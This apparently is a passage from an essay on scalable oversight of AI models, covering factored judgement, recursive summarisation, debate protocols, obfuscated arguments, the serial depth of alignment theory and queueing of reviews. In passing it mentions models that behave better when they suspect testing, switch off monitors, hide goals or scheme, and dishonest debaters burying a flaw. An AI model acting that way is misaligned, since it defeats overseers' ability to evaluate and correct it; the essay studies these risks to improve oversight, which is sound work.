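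With one of those settings, nine false claims passed. In eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the evidence was that the review called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentioned that one was a college graduate. This was clear from the whole review, but not from any short quotation. Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Every subclaim sounded relevant, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations.

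Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A critic can make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without saying so in any one sentence.

The method also took a lot of work for such short texts. The larger trees took about 32 judgements per review, while an average reader would finish a 5,000-character review in about four minutes. The method could save effort only on much longer texts, and Ought hoped eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

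### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, though the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each section, then groups of summaries, until only one summary was left. The people who trained the model compared each summary only with the passage or summaries it was made from, so they could supervise the work without reading the book. Having people read whole books instead would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

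In the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any single step, because errors from each level accumulated.

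Readers of whole books could see things that the separate steps lost. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and described a marriage proposal. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until much later, and a love affair may develop through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. Summaries could also give a detail too much space. The best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir from one version of the model gave two of its eight sentences to a woman called Laura and her cancer.

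Current models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need to work in sections, but the people who judge their work still have limited time. Errors also still accumulate when one answer depends on another. EleutherAI, a research group, measured this accumulation with GPT-3 on nested arithmetic. When GPT-3 worked through a problem one step at a time, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to answer at once, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. Splitting the problem helped at every depth, but a single wrong step made the final answer wrong.

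*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) avoids long chains by combining judgements from experts who each know only part of the subject. An expert who cannot identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is right 70% of the time will then choose the ruled-out option 10% of the time. A laboratory that observes the 10% can calculate the 70%, even though nobody has identified any right answers. For the same precision, it needs almost four times as many judgements in this example as it would with an answer key, but a large panel could make them in parallel. The resulting accuracy score does not show why the model gets the other 30% wrong.

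### Debate

Most steps in a long argument are usually sound, so checking them all wastes most of the judges' time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system find the step worth checking. The two systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers, a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

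*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a company's software, and a second claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing its calculation. The second disputes one step, a call to a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can now settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the change.

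A similar exchange can settle a very long calculation. Suppose one system claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes", and states what was in the computer's memory halfway through. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and the opponent picks a half that does. The first system then states what was in memory at the midpoint of that half, and the two repeat the process. After 20 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. A computation twice as long would need one more round.

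In complexity theory terms, a judge working alone in a reasonable time can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. With debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. For some of these problems, the known methods take astronomically many steps.

This result assumes that both systems play perfectly. The opponent must always identify the half that contains the error, which may take unlimited computing power. The judge must get the last step right. Both sides must also agree on what each step means, which is possible for machine-checked proofs but not for most claims about AI models.

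The 20 rounds of a debate must happen in order, but AI systems could probably complete them quickly, and the person makes only one judgement, so even a single judge needs less time. Extra judges could repeat the judgement to catch mistakes, or judge other debates, but they would do little to speed up this one.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. Having two debating systems choose the pixels raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it received six pixels of each image, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it received four.

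### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and reported in 2020 that debaters often could not find the error in a dishonest opponent's argument. The dishonest debater could make an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, without either knowing where, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Someone can defend a false statement F with an argument whose error is hard to find. He picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which without settling A. He can then split each claim again, and after ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. An honest opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the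 same about a long and correct argument, and a judge who samples a few claims will probably find nothing wrong with either argument.

A thousand judges could check all 1,024 claims at once, which would defeat this trick as long as people could judge each claim. More judges would not help if there were trillions of claims, or if each one was too hard to judge. For example, let x be the product of two huge secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime. A dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor of x. To identify a false claim, the opponent would have to find a factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on how hard that is.

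*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. In the software example, the first system would have to document why every piece of its code works. Debaters who go straight to the disputed step avoid most of that writing.

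### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Prover–estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, tries to keep this advantage by letting the opponent express uncertainty about where the flaw is. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, predicts whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. In the final round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover is rewarded if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent or wrong in the predicted direction, and penalised if the error is in the other direction.

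Suppose the prover splits a false answer into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, while maintaining that one of them must be false. The prover can challenge any subclaim, but it will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point, so the prover earns very little reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that leave a dishonest prover almost nothing to gain, using computing power comparable to the prover's.

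"Comparable" leaves out a large factor in the bound on the estimator's work. The factor is 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. It is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if every split produces just a few subclaims.

An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, if the chance that each subclaim's answer is wrong is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. That majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps to hold, a 1% doubt about each could overturn it, so ρ is 100.

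Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in a split. The method therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than for those that rest on long chains of reasoning. A prover with an unstable argument loses even when its conclusion is right, so a laboratory using the method would sometimes hold back a safe model because nobody could find a stable enough argument for its safety.

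The honest prover's guaranteed reward is also small. In a debate with d levels it is 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5, while the largest reward in a single round is 1. Training would have to respond to a reward that small despite the noise in human judgements.

The first version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main result wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that stable arguments always exist when there is enough independent evidence, but that the judge needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent. Ten tests of an AI model are not independent if the model behaves better in all of them because it suspects it is being tested. Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol did not solve her original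 examples. She said that judges could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that she wanted a way to recognise the good ones.

A first attempt to train AI systems with this protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a model debate reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The model had about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models replaced the human judge. The debaters settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou think the cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how training works, rather than the size of the models. That is hard to establish with such a small model, and they also trained the estimator to predict accurately instead of using the protocol's own reward.

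### Recent experiments with judges

People have had mixed success as judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Some read a debate between two AI systems, and others consulted a single AI adviser that argued for one side. Debate led to more accurate judgements in both groups. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the debate or consultation, confidence rose by 20.0% with the adviser and by 9.9% with debate. Among sceptics who were right both times, it rose by 10.4% with the adviser and by 16.7% with debate. Compared with the adviser, debate seems to have left people less sure of some mistakes and more sure of some correct answers. But each judgement was about a single factual claim, a much smaller question than whether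 to release a model.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) found no such benefit in two studies on questions from several fields. One study showed people opposing arguments, and in the other a model guided their research. Neither group did better overall than people who consulted a model as they liked. The model was highly accurate, which left little room for improvement, but the same will be true whenever people oversee a system that is more accurate than they are.

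Presentation may also affect a judge's verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) keeps the facts, citations and conclusion of each speech fixed and changes only how the speaker connects them, which is a good test of whether style alone can change a verdict. If it can, adding more judges would not remove the error, because people tend to share the same biases.

A laboratory short of people might want to use AI systems as judges. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is discouraging for that plan, at least if the judges are weak models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more hopeful about weak judges, but it cites an earlier comparison of oversight methods in four games, where every method did worse as the system being overseen grew stronger. Debate still had the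 highest success rate for a given gap in ability.

These experiments measured accuracy and confidence under different kinds of help. They do not show how elapsed time changes with the number of judges, so the 90 minutes in the example above is still only a calculation.

### Who chooses the questions

Factored judgement can spare reviewers most of the reading, remembering and checking that understanding a large system would otherwise require, but somebody still has to decide what to ask. In Ought's experiment, the expert read the whole film review before writing the argument, so one person had understood the text before any judge began. OpenAI's program could divide books into sections by length because every section needed the same treatment, but an AI model can't be divided that way.

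In the example of the 300-page report, all 625 small answers could be correct and the conclusion could still be wrong. If the model left its monitors on only because it recognised the tests, the tree would need a question about that. The worker who split the main question had ten minutes and had not read the report, so she would have to know already that some models behave this way. In a debate, the opposing system could raise the point if it knew about the behaviour and could explain to the judge why it mattered.

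Even a well-chosen question can be hard to answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how relevant an experiment on one model is when judging whether a newer AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). This is a small part of a safety assessment, but experts may disagree about it, and a mistake could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Splitting the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of AI safety research.

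Choosing the questions is therefore on the critical path, and adding judges will not shorten it much. Reviewers could save time by reusing the previous model's question tree, but it would have no question about a behaviour that first appeared in the new model.

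## Problems that need new concepts

A worker can check whether a model recognises its tests only if somebody has already thought of that possibility. Some understanding may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, and hiring more reviewers might do little to bring those ideas sooner. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element, when heated, gives off light at its own set of wavelengths. Over the next fifty years laboratories measured thousands of these wavelengths, and they could divide the work however they liked. But nobody could explain hydrogen's wavelengths until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913, and twice as many spectroscopists would mostly have produced more measurements.

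### Serial depth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argued that AI safety depends on theory of this kind. Yudkowsky had founded one of the first organisations to study the risks of advanced AI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). FAI stands for friendly AI, his name for a system whose goals stay good for people even as it improves itself. He thought the most likely reason for failing to build one was the serial depth of the research, meaning how many insights have to build on one another before anyone has a good enough theory of stable self-improvement. He thought work on friendly AI was "mathier and more insight-based", whereas people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces and a lot of computing power. He therefore expected economic growth to speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.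 He wrote that he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai gave an example in which unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world does ten units of the first and one of the second each year. Without economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Safety researchers complete 100 units by then in either case, because growth speeds up both kinds of work equally. But growth leaves less time for anything that takes a fixed number of calendar years. Dai had in mind some event that would change the world's priorities, and Yudkowsky had in mind a theory that somebody has to think through.

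Katja Grace replied that growth should have the opposite effect. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, she argues that people in a more productive economy each get more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise do in parallel, which helps projects that are hard to divide. She concedes that the argument would be different if growth sped up most activities but not people's ability to think. This exception may well apply to reviewers, who can hand more and more of their experiments to AI agents but can't think any faster.

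Yudkowsky's choice of bottleneck looks worse now than when he made it. Developers now train large networks, then test and release them without a theory of stable self-improvement. He could answer that this is why the systems are dangerous. But a 2013 estimate of the critical path of AI oversight, based on the theory he thought most important, would have left out most of what reviewers now do.

### Four pieces of 25 years

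Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, turned the argument into a toy model in 2022. In the model, aligning an advanced AI system (getting it to pursue the goals people intend) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks that different people work on at the same time, so in principle 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four pieces, each requiring 25 years of work that must be done in sequence.

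If the four long pieces can be done at the same time, the whole job takes at least 25 years. Forty people are enough to reach that minimum, with four working on the long pieces while the other 36 complete five chunks each. The maximum speed-up is therefore 40. Amdahl's law would put it at 10, because it treats the 100 person-years of work on the long pieces as a single chain.

Soares used the model to argue against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying their work helps safety even more. In the model, if dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if the world gets all 900 person-years of divisible research in return.

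The numbers are invented, and Soares says his real picture is more complicated. He chose a period of about a generation because he thinks technical fields often build up around slightly wrong concepts, until people come along who know enough to see the problem and are young enough to find a new angle on it. He doubts that any amount of money or talent could get a field through this three times in five years. His examples of work that needs years of one person's thought are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry.

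General relativity supports him only in part. Einstein had the founding idea in 1907 and the final equations in November 1915. A large staff probably would not have shortened those eight years by much, but eight years is much less than 25. Part of the chain was also complete before Einstein started, because mathematicians had already developed the geometry he needed, for other purposes. His friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it in 1912. Once the equations existed, other people could work from them straight away, and Karl Schwarzschild found the first exact solution in about a month.

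### How much of a review needs theory

Soares thinks some AI research can be divided. His clearest case is the study of an artificial mind that already exists. With good enough transparency tools and a comprehensible enough mind, enough researchers could work out what it was thinking and how. He doubts that this will happen in practice, but if it did, he could imagine most of the human effort in alignment going into understanding the first such mind. As a rule of thumb, he expects work to be easier to divide the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, and harder the more it depends on having the right theory.

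Reviewers examine existing systems. By Soares's account, then, a large review could be fast with good enough tools, and his 25-year pieces apply to oversight only where reviewers lack the concepts to describe what they are looking for.

Much of the work of reviewing an AI model doesn't need new concepts. To measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, reviewers need a definition of "dangerous" and enough time. To find out why it switched off a monitor in one logged session, they need tracing tools that already exist, although these often fail. It is much harder to establish that a model has no hidden goal that would affect its behavior only in some new situation. Researchers don't agree on what a goal inside a neural network is, so they can't yet specify what a complete search for one would involve. But a regulator may be able to act without knowing whether the model has such a goal,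 for example by denying it access to anything it could use to do serious harm. Chemists similarly used Kirchhoff and Bunsen's spectral method to identify elements for half a century before anyone could explain why it worked.

Research on the internals of neural networks offers a small test of how long it takes to find a missing concept. By 2020, researchers examining single neurons in image-recognition networks had found some that responded to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Labelling more neurons would not have solved this problem. Some of the researchers suspected superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Anthropic worked out the idea in very small networks in 2022, and in 2023 used it to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that were easier to interpret. In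 2024 it extracted about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Any number of people or AI systems can share the work of labelling these features.

This took about four years, and then the work divided very well. But in 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that such features did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave this line of research lower priority. Some safety researchers now think that too many people joined the field too soon, because a method that explains half of a model's behaviour produces interesting results even if the important part lies in the last 1%. Many people had come to work on a concept that may be only partly right, much as Soares's account of technical fields would predict.

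Reviewers have to repeat a slow test for every new model, but once somebody has developed a missing concept, all later reviews can use it. A piece of theory that takes 25 years to develop therefore does not add 25 years to the review of each model. Until the concept exists, though, no review can reach the standard of understanding that depends on it, and the developer has to wait, accept a lower standard or restrict what the model can do.

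### Evidence from funerals and citations

Soares supports his point about generations by citing the physicist Max Planck, who remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If Planck was right, how fast a field changes its concepts depends partly on how long people live, which hiring does not affect.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the remark on the life sciences. They compared the flow of articles in the narrow subfields of 452 eminent researchers who had died prematurely with the flow in the subfields of similar scientists who had lived. After a death, the researcher's collaborators published far fewer articles in the subfield. Articles by everyone else increased by 8.6% on average, according to an earlier version of the paper. These additional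 articles drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

This shows that an eminent scientist can hold back a field, but it doesn't fit Planck's remark very well, because many of the new articles came from people who had not worked in the field before rather than from a generation that had grown up in it. Some of their ideas probably already existed in neighbouring fields. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers kept outsiders away. A funder could lower some of those barriers by paying outsiders directly, even while the eminent scientist is still alive. The effect is also modest. If a missing concept became 8.6% likelier to be found each year, an average wait of 25 years would fall to 23, although the increase in highly cited work suggests that this may understate the gain.

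Having more people in a field may make new ideas harder to notice. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers and found that in years when a field published more, citations went disproportionately to already famous papers. The list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely to join it. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to about 50,000, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from about 9% to about 12%. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers and referees fall back on well-known work. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by a veteran immunologist, discusses their argument and reports that most disciplines publish about 16 times as many papers as they did fifty years ago.

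If this carries over to AI oversight, doubling the number of researchers would produce more findings but leave each new idea with a smaller share of attention. However, a field's list of famous papers could be stable either because the field is stuck or because researchers have found the right concept and keep citing the paper that introduced it, and citation counts cannot show which is true.

The best-known evidence on team size has a similar weakness. It comes from a 2019 study by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans of citation patterns in 65 million papers, patents and software projects. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), they found that teams of three or fewer more often introduced new ideas, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their discoveries often became topics that large teams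 pursued later.

Their measure, the disruption index, sorts the later papers that cite a given paper or anything in its reference list:

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means later researchers treated the paper as a fresh start, and a score near −1 means they treated it as an addition to earlier work. A 1995 paper with a strongly negative score reported that physicists had made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years earlier. The score is fair, since the experiment developed an old idea. But the work won a share of a Nobel Prize, and physicists surely understood the subject better afterwards.

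A dispute in October 2026 has put even the direction of the result in doubt. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that for scientific papers the advantage of small teams is largely an artifact of measurement. The suspected cause is the length of reference lists. Suppose each later paper that cites yours has an independent 2% chance of also citing each of your references. About 67% of those papers will cite none of your references if you list 20, but only about 30% will cite none if you list 60. The longer list makes your work look less disruptive even though the idea is the same.

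Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the original index shows no such systematic dependence, and that the critics' alternative measure misclassifies developmental work as disruptive. They also report that larger teams remain more likely to produce strongly developmental papers after controlling for the length of the reference list. Wu is defending his own earlier result. Both sides compare finished papers by different teams, so neither can say whether adding people to a team would have produced a particular idea sooner.

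Benjamin Jones proposed in 2009 that ideas get harder to reach because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, which he called the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying longer or by specialising. Among American inventors, the age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, team size was growing by about 17% per decade, and people were becoming less likely to switch fields. This is a worry for oversight if the missing concept has to come from someone who knows several fields well. But at 0.6 years per decade, the burden would add only a year and a half to a researcher's training over Soares's 25 years. AI safety is also a young field with much less to read than physics.

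None of these studies measures how long people waited for a specific idea. Mathematics allows a more direct test, because conjectures and their proofs can be dated. In 2013 Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette studied the time between the two. They could not reject the simplest model, in which each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being proved each year, which implies an average wait of a century. If the rate had stayed constant while the number of mathematicians grew enormously, that would strongly support Yudkowsky and Soares. But Hisano and Sornette warned that their list was incomplete, and that population growth made it nearly impossible to recover the true distribution from so few cases.

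### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the original proposal for AI safety via debate, disputed Yudkowsky's argument in 2013 in the comments on the post. He thought it relied on several claims, including that one particular theory would decide the outcome and that its serial depth was the main difficulty. He gave each claim at most even odds, and put the chance that all of them were true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by splitting it into many conditions and ignoring the other routes to the same result. He gave odds of between two and four to one in favour of safety containing problems that depend heavily on insight and are hard to divide.

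Christiano also questioned whether extra people would do any harm. He compared the argument to the claim, which he found absurd, that more engineers on a dam make it less likely that anyone will understand the dam before it is finished, because one of them might stumble on a makeshift way to build it. His point holds for dams, where engineers already have the theory they need and the extra ones can apply it. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI resembles a dam in this respect.

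In a later interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) asked Christiano whether it would be good for all AI work, on safety and on capabilities, to go 20% faster. He said it would make little difference to alignment, since it would mostly bring everything forward. People sometimes cite the interview as his rejection of the claim that safety research divides badly, but this answer is about speed and gives no argument about how the research divides. It does suggest that he did not expect a long chain of theory to dominate, because such a chain would make faster progress plainly bad. Elsewhere in the interview he named three areas of uncertainty in alignment, one conceptual and two that he thought were well suited to experiments.

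### Backing several approaches at once

A field that needs a new idea can pursue several candidates at once. In a 1990 paper on the division of cognitive labour, the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can choose between two methods. If they all pick the more promising method, nobody tries the other, even though the community would be more likely to succeed if some did. Kitcher argued that ambition can correct this, because a researcher who joins the neglected method has fewer rivals for the credit.

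Suppose a hundred researchers working on one approach have a 30% chance of finding the concept they need, and twenty have a 20% chance. Splitting the hundred evenly across five equally promising approaches raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 30% to 67%, if the approaches succeed or fail independently. The split doesn't speed up any single approach, so if each takes 25 years, finding the concept still takes 25 years.

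Trying several approaches at once can still shorten the wait when nobody knows how long each will take. If every approach eventually succeeds and is equally likely to take any time between 25 and 45 years, a single approach takes 35 years on average. With five approaches, the first success comes after about 28 years on average, and with a hundred, after about 25. Adding approaches reduces the delay due to bad luck, but cannot shorten the wait below 25 years.

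Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, shares Soares's worry in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023). He argues that if powerful AI is close, existing teams may not have enough time to work in sequence, so the field should pursue more approaches that would fail for different reasons. He thinks the field is short of research leads, people who have their own account of the danger and a plan for dealing with it. Engineers and research assistants are much easier to train. He says that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, shrank partly because it could not find or train enough managers, while MIRI hired five people soon after one promising researcher joined, despite a long hiring freeze. These are anecdotes in a memo he wrote for discussion, but they suggest that a sudden increase in funding would mostly enlarge existing approaches.

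### Turning theory into separate problems

Plans to give alignment research to AI agents have made the question more practical, because a laboratory can start thousands of agents at once but can't give them more calendar time. Safety researchers who compare research directions for this purpose consider separately how many tasks depend on one another and how long each task takes. Building test environments divides very well, but each environment still takes a good deal of time. Experiments on a model's behaviour also divide well, since one project rarely has to wait for another. Theoretical work on how an AI system's concepts correspond to human ones divides badly, because nobody knows how to break up its central problem.

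Faster-thinking agents might also find a missing concept sooner, but people would still have to learn it, just as mathematicians still have to learn the ideas behind the Riemann proof.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published an alignment agenda for dividing up the theoretical work itself. Its staff sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, around a proposed method such as debate. They look for gaps in the argument and try to restate each one as a precise problem in an established field, such as complexity theory. Then they fund specialists in that field, who may never have worked on AI safety. In July 2025 the institute started a fund of more than £15 million for this kind of work.

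Prover–estimator debate, which the institute's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving helped design, shows what this approach can do and where it may fall short. Other researchers could repair its first version because it was a theorem with stated assumptions, but Barnes says her original examples remained unsolved. Restating a vague problem precisely enough for outsiders to work on it requires judging what matters, and the people restating it may leave out the part that needed a new idea.

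## Review times when reviewers are added

Restating a problem for outside specialists does not help until one of them has time to work on it. Cases at drug regulators and software companies also wait in a queue before anyone looks at them. The total time for a case is its waiting time plus its review time. Adding reviewers can remove most of the wait without anyone reviewing faster, so records that give only the total can make review look much easier to divide than it is.

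### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose an office has one reviewer, who takes ten days per case on average. Cases arrive at random, about one every 11 days, so the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. If review lengths also vary at random (the standard model assumes many short reviews and a few very long ones), the average case takes 100 days from arrival to decision. On average, nine cases are ahead of a new one, including the one under review. Each of them needs another ten days, and the new case then takes ten days itself. In general, the average total time is S/(1−ρ), where S is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy.

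A second reviewer, who takes cases from the same queue, cuts the average total to 12.5 days.

| Reviewers | Days waiting | Days under review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 4 | less than 0.1 | 10 | 10.0 |

Going from one reviewer to two cut the total time per case to an eighth, but the reviewers did not divide the work on each case. Each case still has one reviewer and takes ten days to review, so adding reviewers cannot bring the total below ten days. A third reviewer would save only about two days, far less than the totals for one and two reviewers might suggest.

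If the two reviewers could split every case perfectly and finish it in five days, the average total time would be 9.1 days. L(N) measures this gain from splitting cases, which here saves only about three days more than sharing the queue. In an office with a long queue, even a large fall in total time is therefore weak evidence about whether people can divide a single review.

The example also assumes that either reviewer can take any case. If one handles only biology and the other only computer security, and each gets half the cases, the average total time is 18 days instead of 12.5, because a biology case may wait while the security reviewer is free. Dividing work among specialists therefore adds waiting time, as well as the work of combining their findings.

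When reviewers are nearly always busy, small changes in caseload or staffing have large effects on review times. If the lone reviewer receives 5% more cases, the average total time rises from 100 days to about 180. With 10% more it would eventually reach 1,000 days, and with 20% more the queue would grow without limit. A few hires or resignations will therefore change review times greatly in such an office, even though nobody has become better or worse at reviewing.

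### Pipelining

An office can also increase its throughput by pipelining, which means working on several cases at once, each at a different stage. Suppose a review of an AI model has three stages of 30 days each. One team tests the model's behaviour, another studies its internals, and a third combines the findings. Each review takes 90 days, but the testers can start on the next model as soon as they finish their own stage. If enough models are waiting, the office reaches a decision every 30 days.

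If the developer may not start a new model until the reviewers have approved the last one, the testers work for 30 days and then wait 60 days for the other two teams. If training takes 90 days, they wait another 90 for the next model. The office then reaches a decision every 180 days, and each team is idle five-sixths of the time. No other models are waiting for review, so extra reviewers can help only by dividing the work on the current one.

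Guessing ahead can save time here, as it can when reviewers choose their next test. A developer could start training a successor before the reviewers reached a verdict on the current model, and discard the successor if they rejected that model. If they rejected one model in ten, the developer would save 90 days in nine cases out of ten and waste up to 90 days of computing in the other. This would not help if the review was meant to keep an unexamined model from helping to build its successor.

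### Drug reviewers

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications that companies sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1977 and 2000, and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. Some of that gain came from applications spending less time waiting. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees, and it hired nearly 600 new reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. BioCentury's *FDA claims success in speeding up approvals* (1994) reports that Congress had told the agency to clear an overdue backlog equal to more than six months of normal receipts. If an office takes cases in order and clears them only as fast as they arrive, a new application waits six months behind a backlog of that size, so removing the backlog saves six months even if nobody reviews any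 faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 26.6 months before the 1992 law and 9.9 months after another law in 2012. By this rough estimate, clearing the overdue backlog would explain about a third of the fall. Shorter waits may also explain some of the rest, since *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* cites a study by Olson that linked a heavier workload to longer reviews even after the fees began. The deadlines that the agency agreed to meet may have contributed too. The gain per person must have shrunk at some point, because at 3.3 months per 100 staff, 600 reviewers would have saved about 20 months, more than the whole fall.

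### A company that doubled its output of code

Software companies now have the opposite problem, because the number of cases is growing faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally examine before merging. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

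The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The pull requests were also larger, and a developer's average monthly output rose from about 5,200 changed lines to 12,500. At the 400 lines an hour that suited Cisco's reviewers, reading one developer's monthly output would take 31 hours instead of 13.

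If a lone reviewer had been busy with reviews 45% of the time, doubling the load would raise that to 90%, and by the queueing formula the total time would rise more than fivefold. The company's delays grew much less. Before the surge, nine in ten changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer were finished within about 63 hours of the author's first work on them. That figure peaked at 114 hours and stayed around 73 hours in 2026.

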